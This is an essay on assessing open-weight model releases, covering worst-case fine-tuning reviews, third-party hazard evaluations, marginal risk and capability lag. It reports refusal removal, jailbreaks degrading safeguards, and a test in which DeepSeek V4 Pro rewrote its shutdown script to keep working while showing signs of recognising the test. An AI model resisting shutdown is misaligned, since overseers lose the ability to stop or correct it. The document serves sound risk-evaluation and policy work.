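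Resistant training is the only one of the three approaches meant to preserve refusals, so in principle it could cover hacking, harassment and propaganda as well as biology. But it has done the worst of the three in independent tests.

### How much tamper resistance would change a release decision?

The number of fine-tuning steps or tokens a safeguard withstands doesn't show whether it is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

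Data may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only fairly harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. That would stop most amateurs, but not a government or a well-funded group. Only one group would have to pay, since others can download the altered model. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable group that is willing to share its work.

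A reasonable standard is that restoring a dangerous ability should cost at least as much as getting it some other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people could already give another open-weight model the same ability for $1 million. If the safeguard on a new model costs $300,000 to undo, the release makes the ability much cheaper to obtain. If it costs $1 million or more, the release adds almost nothing in that field, and a stronger safeguard would not help because attackers would use the other model.

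The safeguard would have to meet this standard against fine-tuning and supplied documents together, on a model as capable as the one the developer plans to publish. None of the methods tested in these studies has done so. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* comes closest, but it failed against the combined attack, and the paper's models were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size.

Filtering that falls short of that standard can still affect the decision to publish. If a filtered model remains less dangerous than models people can already download, even after testers have fine-tuned it and given it a search engine, the developer has a good argument for publishing it. The argument depends on the results of those worst-case tests, because the filter may not have worked. The UK AI Security Institute lists careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights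 among the most important techniques for open-weight models.

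## What can be tested before the weights are published?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about making biological weapons, because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored higher than human experts. People who download the weights can do the same kind of training, so the second score matters more when deciding whether to publish.

A test of a hosted product measures the model, its refusals and the host's filters together, which suits a company deciding whether to put a chatbot online. Someone testing a model whose weights will be public has to assume that the host's safeguards will be gone and that a capable person will fine-tune the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, points out that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated the danger from how often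 their models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the model as released, before anyone fine-tunes it.

### A review step by step

There is no standard procedure. The steps below draw on what OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss and on the advice of the UK AI Security Institute.

1. Name the harms. The developer writes down who might misuse the model, for what, and how much help from the model would be too much. OpenAI's limit in biology, which it calls High capability, is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere.
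2. Test without safeguards. Testers switch off the filters and use a copy that has lost its refusals, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability.
3. Fine-tune towards the worst case. The developer trains a private copy to be as good as possible at the dangerous task, gives it useful tools, and spends about as much as a serious attacker would.
4. Let outsiders audit with full access. Independent testers change the model themselves as well as question it.
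5. Judge the remaining risk. The developer compares the worst results with the limit it set at the start and with models people can already download.
6. Choose a form of release. The options include public weights, a version with some knowledge removed, a limited-weight release, a hosted service and no release at all.
7. Watch what follows. The developer looks for modified copies and reports of misuse, and repeats the tests when better methods appear.

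A developer has to name the harms before testing, because if it set its limit after seeing the results, it could set the limit just above them.

The Institute recommends full access because an auditor who can only send questions and read answers can't find out what a modified model would do. An auditor learns the least from an ordinary customer account, more from an account without filters, and more still from a service that runs the auditor's fine-tuning jobs on the developer's computers. With a copy of the weights, the auditor can try any method, including ones the developer hasn't thought of, but the copy could leak. A leak does little harm if the developer publishes the model anyway, but a lot if the audit finds that the model is too dangerous to publish. Auditors can avoid most of that risk by working on the developer's machines.

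Other people can check a review only if the developer reports on it. Casper and colleagues argue for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights, and the Institute offers an example checklist of questions for such a report.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It then simulated the attack by applying its best reinforcement learning methods to a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced the refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving most of the model's general ability.

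For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering questions from public and private biology datasets. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had its closed o3 model insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

It compared the result with a version of o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

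| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
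| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts on both tests of finding errors. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well on these as o3, and scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser.

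The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Both can be done for far less than a million dollars, so ordinary attackers could have achieved much of the worst case.

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text. The model had a command line, standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked websites with solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on them than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error and the score was still below o3's. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

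Training helped less here partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little. The model didn't try it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on a good approach. Three other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions, each raised the score by at most four percentage points.

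OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions were below High capability in both fields. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. It first compared fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the review, and both were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

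OpenAI had asked SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to check its method. These outside reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory errors and updated an old virology test. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model, but OpenAI had done the fine-tuning, so SecureBio's results depended on how well OpenAI had attacked its own model.

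### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) was more independent but had less access. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, which covers the V4 Pro version it released on 13 August 2026. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings.

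Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured ability, 13 behaviour and 7 resistance to attack. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control (a model evading human supervision or shutdown). Concordia tested V4 Pro with and without DeepSeek's service-level safeguards, and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

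In all five fields, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it outscored human experts on some tests, and Concordia thinks it could help people who lack the knowledge with tasks such as solving laboratory problems.

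When testers used jailbreaks that they adjusted as they went, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's service-level safeguards made a large difference, improving the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The best-known result comes from a test of loss of control. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the model worked in an environment containing a script to switch it off when a task was finished. V4 Pro rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without the service-level safeguards, and in 12% with them. In one run, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

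Neither figure predicts how often this would happen in ordinary use. Concordia AI urges caution because V4 Pro often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. According to Faisal, it showed such signs in 80% of the shutdown runs without safeguards. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or treat the script as a puzzle to solve, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

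The wording of the instructions also affects the results. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, on another DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash. The model disabled the shutdown script in 39% of runs when the testers only warned it that it would be stopped, but in about 2% when they told it to allow the shutdown. The difference between Concordia's two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. DeepSeek's safeguards prevented about 70% of the rewrites, but they don't come with the weights.

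The evaluation has two gaps as a guide to publishing weights. Concordia tested the model through DeepSeek's service without changing the weights, so even the results without safeguards include whatever restraint DeepSeek had trained into the model. Fine-tuning could make the results worse, so they are only a starting point for a worst-case estimate. The report also appeared about 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model, too late to inform that release, though it can inform DeepSeek's next one.

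### Why a good result may be too reassuring

Testers can easily fail to bring out a model's full ability. The number of attempts they allow makes a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

OpenAI used 12 attempts for its hacking scores. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, and a 99% chance in 100. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but they would matter much less to someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws.

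OpenAI lists other reasons why its worst case may have been too mild. Its training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and its harnesses were simple. It also didn't retrain the model on the dangerous documents it had filtered out earlier. It had some evidence that doing so would bring no quick gain, since the filtering had roughly halved some of the biology data without clearly affecting the model's biology scores.

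Tests also stop being useful when they become too easy. OpenAI no longer reports results for high-school-level hacking challenges because models solve too many of them. The long-answer biology questions have a similar problem, since a model can beat experts on them and still do worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Tests can also be too hard. Every model scored zero on the simulated network attacks, which doesn't show whether a model is months or years from success. Testers can learn more by counting completed steps, as government testers did with Kimi K3, or by giving the model part of the solution and seeing whether it can finish.

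Writing new test questions takes a lot of expert work. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down more than 100 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online. OpenAI kept 52 of them, with three questions each, and had 12 other experts answer a selection for a human baseline. If the questions become public, developers may train later models on them, and experts then have to write new ones.

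A developer that tests its own model has a reason to prefer some results. OpenAI chose the limit, carried out the attack, picked the comparison models and made the final decision. Each choice left room for judgement, though this does not mean that OpenAI cheated. The choice of tests can also affect how capable a model appears. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran some tests that DeepSeek's technical report on V4 had left out, and V4 did worse on them than DeepSeek's own results suggested. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results. DeepSeek's report was about general ability, where a high score helps sales, but in a safety review the developer benefits from a low score and can get one simply by not trying very hard.

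The fee in Concordia's contract did not depend on the findings, which reduced this pressure. But a testing company may still hope for more work from the same customer. A regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay the testers instead.

Finally, attackers may later have better methods than the testers did, so the developer needs a margin between the worst test result and its limit. In August 2025, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on average, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability. That gave some margin in biology, but perhaps not much, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, launched that July, as High in that field. A tester can estimate how quickly a margin will shrink by applying this year's methods to last year's model and measuring how far the score rises.

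### Staged release and early access for defenders

Staged release, which the UK AI Security Institute recommends, lets a developer learn more from a hosted service before publishing the weights. Real users will try things that testers missed, and the host can see which jailbreaks work and which harmful tasks people attempt. But the hosted stage can't show what the model would do after hostile fine-tuning, so it can't replace worst-case tests.

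Tencent, the Chinese internet company, launched its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026 and published the weights 16 days later, along with a safety evaluation card (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). Two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, had worked with Tencent to test Hy4 before its release (Stan, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, 2026). It is therefore practical for a commercial developer to have outside firms test a large open-weight model before releasing it.

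Tencent (2026) weakened this approach by announcing at the launch that the weights would follow within days. If the hosted stage had revealed a serious problem, the company would have had to break a public promise. A developer could avoid this by announcing the conditions for publishing the weights instead of a date.

Defenders can also use the model before publication to look for flaws that attackers would later find with it, as Z.AI's selected security partners could with GLM-5.3. That period has to be long enough for defenders to repair the flaws and for customers to install the repairs, which may take months for equipment such as hospital devices. Companies that make DNA to order could check whether the model helps customers get around their screening.

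Early access also produces evidence about the model's hacking ability. If the partners quickly use the model to find hundreds of serious flaws, the developer has learned something that no set of practice challenges could show, and it can delay releasing the weights. Hosted access is usually enough for this work and avoids giving the partners a file that could leak.

### What a review costs

OpenAI's paper doesn't give the cost of the gpt-oss review, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. That would cost roughly $8.4 million at about $4 an hour, the price implied by the protein experiments of Maiwald and colleagues. An attack costing $1 million, the bottom of OpenAI's seven-figure range, would therefore have added about 12% to the computing cost.

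Fine-tuning costs more for larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 20 times as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-120b, so the same amount of fine-tuning could cost $20 million. But reviewers only have to match what a plausible attacker could spend. Removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the gain in biology, so reviewers could have found most of the danger in that field with a much cheaper attack.

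Experts may be harder to find than processors. Besides the scientists who worked on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had 19 people with doctorates and laboratory experience answer the ProtocolQA questions. A developer can reuse private tests on its next model, so the first review is the most expensive. Small developers would need shared tests or outside help, and few could repeat OpenAI's attack, which relied on the company's own training software.

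A review also takes time. OpenAI's lasted at least a few weeks, since it began before Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 and ended by 5 August. Much of the work can happen while the developer is earning money from the hosted model. Hy4's 16 days would be enough to repeat existing tests, but probably too few to fine-tune a large model for several kinds of harm, let outsiders try their own attacks and act on what they find. A small open model needs much less time. If it is clearly weaker than existing downloads in every dangerous field, a few days of tests without refusals may be enough to confirm that.

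## How much does one more release add to what is already available?

When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, a criminal could already download GLM-5.2, buy illegally resold access to a closed model, or use ordinary hacking tools. K3's marginal risk is the risk it added beyond what those options already posed. A model weaker than those already public can still add a lot of risk if it makes an existing kind of attack much cheaper.

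### Estimating marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people could do without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models make the harm worse than existing tools already do.
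5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to show how large the marginal risk was. Researchers can easily skip the second step. For example, they may show that a model answers dangerous questions but not check whether a search engine answers them too. In their own worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which are hard to defend against.

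The conclusion about software flaws dates from when Llama 2 was among the best open-weight models, so it needs to be reassessed. The table applies the six steps to one cyber threat and one biological threat in late 2026.

| Step | A gang breaking into poorly defended companies | A novice trying to make a known dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The gang has some skill and wants to attack many companies cheaply | The novice has little laboratory experience and wants advice throughout |
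| Existing risk | High, since such break-ins are common | Attacks are very rare but could be catastrophic |
| Existing defences | Software updates, access controls, monitoring for intruders | Screening of DNA orders, laboratory controls, disease surveillance |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Tests on real software and simulated networks, and reports of real attacks | Mostly tests of how well models answer questions |
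| Ease of defence | Moderate: fixes exist for most weaknesses, but many companies are slow to install them | Hard: better screening helps, but vaccines and treatments take a long time |
| Main uncertainty | How well models do against active defenders | Whether good answers lead to success in a laboratory |

Break-ins are frequent enough that a large increase should eventually show up in the records, but biological attacks are too rare for that. If a release doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, a century of records would probably still contain no attack. Estimates of marginal risk in biology therefore have to come from experiments.

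### When small additions add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises expected harm by no more than 5% over what is already public. After 20 releases that each raise it by the full 5%, expected harm is more than two and a half times what it was at the start, though every developer could truthfully say it added little.

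Small improvements in skill can also have large effects, because an attacker usually has to complete a whole chain of steps. In a simplified attack with 32 independent and equally hard steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the attack about 19% of the time, and at 98% about 52%. A developer who reported only the per-step gain from 95% to 98% would make the release sound much safer than it was.

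A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing every new model with what people could download on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026, but this would attribute risk created by earlier releases to the newest one. Blocking the newest release would not remove that risk.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single developer can't undo its rivals' releases, so it can reasonably take them as given. A government making a rule for many developers can affect the whole series of releases, so it should count what they add together. It should also be wary of developers that use each other's models to justify their own releases. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was reviewing gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition. Two companies with similar unreleased models could each argue that the other was about to publish anyway.

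### The UK measurement of July 2026

Capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. It matters for marginal risk because it shows how much of the frontier's ability people can't yet download. The best measurements of this lag are for hacking ability.

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of this kind, covering GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

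At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new.

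AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one task with Opus 4.5. A release can therefore add risk by making attacks cheaper, even if it adds no new ability. However, these figures use advertised prices and exclude tasks that either model sometimes failed.

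The study's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Because there were few networks, AISI treats the lag of almost seven months as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks. When a model got stuck, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The results don't apply to other fields, such as biology.

They also don't predict what happens next. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps.

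### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, about a week after the model's hosted launch and four days before Moonshot published the weights. The two governments therefore had evidence about a frontier-weight release before it became irreversible.

They used "The Last Ones" and a public test called ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a version of V8 with a known flaw, along with the fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for intermediate results, such as making the program crash. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average ExploitBench score of the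 leading American models.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at it until then, but clearly worse than the best closed models. TechInformed explains that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean finishing half of the work.

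K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. With only ten runs, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in.

The table probably understates K3's marginal risk from criminal use. The testers switched off the American models' service-level safeguards to see the most those models could do. The public versions have these safeguards on, so they will do less for a criminal than the scores show. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, even on the hosted service.

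The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers ran only some of their usual tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.2 and questions about biology

CAISI, the American centre, had already assessed GLM-5.2 on its own in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July. Its testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. They asked the model sensitive questions about biology, with and without publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models, and in more detail. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

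In the hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without any stated criminal purpose. This may help explain why SaferAI, which gave the model tasks rather than openly malicious requests, saw no refusals.

CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place and calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. That makes the results a weak guide to marginal risk. So does the design of the biology test, which measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident, detailed and wrong answer would score as a serious failure of the safeguards, even though it might hinder a novice.

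To estimate marginal risk, testers would need to know whether a novice with GLM-5.2 gets further than one with a search engine and older open-weight models. The Next Web reports that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. That suggests its answers are often good, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the model helps a novice.

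### Why estimates of the lag differ

By October 2026, the strongest open-weight model for hacking was Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports where it stood on an index of security tests kept by the research group Epoch AI, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

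Other estimates of the lag differ. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks that put the lag at 5.7 months. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
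| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's combined hacking score | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

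Part of the difference comes from when the counting starts. AISI measured the time between two release dates. Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 was already available in mid-September, when the American centre published an assessment of it. Counted from then, the lag based on the same scores is only five or six months. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, and grows until somebody publishes a better one.

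The gap to the frontier also varies by subject, though not in a consistent way. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while figures from Epoch AI suggest that open-weight models as a group are further behind in hacking. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on several general tests but was far behind in hacking, so a general score would have been a poor guide to its hacking ability. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, and an American government adviser has accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would contain little about advanced hacking.

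Open-weight models tend to look better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people running them may use outside hosts, some of which run open-weight models badly.

Results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from about 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. The lag measured with a low limit may therefore not hold for an attacker who uses more tokens.

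When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a model 5.7 months behind could handle tasks only about half as long.

### What a lag buys defenders

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic tried to use that time in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

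The head start lasted about five months. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other open-weight model the firm had tested.

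Publishing a security fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, before most users have installed the fix. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

Defenders therefore have less time than the lag suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag is five months and that defenders need one month to find a flaw, one to repair it and two to get the repair to most users. They finish a month before an equivalent open-weight model is released. If the flaw is in hospital equipment that takes six months to update, they finish three months after the release. Adding two months to the lag would help the hospital a little, but faster updates would help it more.

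Companies appear to be using the time. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited.

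A lag helps less in biology, where no software update can fix the weakness. The useful preparations are better screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of outbreaks, and stocks of vaccines and protective equipment. Many of these take years, so a six-month lag leaves time for only a small part of the work.

The lag can still serve as a warning. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trailed by three to seven months in biology, people could have downloaded a comparable model by February 2026. That date is unreliable because the measurements of lag come mostly from hacking and general tests. But a government that sees a closed model help novices with dangerous biology should assume it has months to prepare, and start with the measures that work fastest.

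### Evidence of real misuse

The strongest official account of attackers using open-weight language models is a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November. Martin (2026) summarises it in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Since September, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

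Security professionals designed these frameworks to test their clients' defences. One, Artex, was getting the most attention. It was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The frameworks are faster and search more thoroughly than people working without such tools, and they cost little to run on many targets at once.

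The centre did not find that AI had given attackers new abilities. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, the frameworks used tools that a typical attacker could get anyway, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the centre saw. The attacks were also easy to detect, though later frameworks may be quieter. In the six-step method's terms, the added risk so far is more attacks, at a lower cost, against companies with poor existing defences.

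None of this shows how much any single release added. The centre's account groups open-weight models with resold access to closed ones and gives no figures for either. If most attackers relied on resellers, withholding weights would have prevented few of the attacks. A better version of the Artex framework could also increase the number of attacks without any new model.

The timing suggests a link between the rise and GLM-5.3 but doesn't establish one. The rise began in September, when American testers and Anthropic both published assessments of the model. But Kimi K3 had been public since July, and older models were cheaper. To link the rise to one release, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used and whether the attacker would have managed with another. They can sometimes learn which model was used from a seized computer, but they would have to judge for themselves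 whether another would have been enough.

The link to open-weight models is clearer for synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even there, the evidence covers a group of image generators that people have copied and altered many times, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the latest release.

Misuse of closed models is also better documented than misuse of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can examine its logs, count the accounts it has banned and publish the cases. Investigators usually learn about misuse of a privately run copy of an open-weight model only if they catch the attacker or find the model on a seized machine. A count of published cases would therefore make open-weight models look safer than they are.

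Defenders use open-weight models too. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to help fend them off. A full estimate of what a release adds would have to include attacks like this one, which already public weights helped stop.

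## What kinds of threshold could decide whether weights are published?

After testing a model and comparing it with what people can already download, a developer still has to decide what the results mean. Many developers now choose thresholds in advance and publish them in a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. Committing to thresholds in advance makes it harder to pick a convenient limit after seeing the scores. Legislation also treats these frameworks as a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria.

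### Four things a threshold could measure

A threshold could depend on the computing power used in training, the model's dangerous abilities, how those abilities compare with other models', or the risk that remains after safeguards. Any of these thresholds can let a dangerous model through or stop a harmless one.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can measure it | How a dangerous model gets through | How a harmless model gets stopped |
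|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer exactly, outsiders roughly | It is small, specialised or efficiently trained | It is large but old or inefficient |
| Absolute ability | Results on dangerous tasks, against a fixed level | Testers with expert help and a copy that doesn't refuse | Testers fail to bring out its full ability | The test is easier than the real task |
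| Relative ability | The same results, against other models' results | Anyone who can test all the models equally well | The comparison model is dangerous too | The best existing models are all harmless |
| Remaining risk | Likely harm, given the safeguards that will still work | Mostly the developer, with experts on attacks and defences | The developer overrates the safeguards | The developer overrates the attackers |

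Training compute is the easiest to check. For a language model, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

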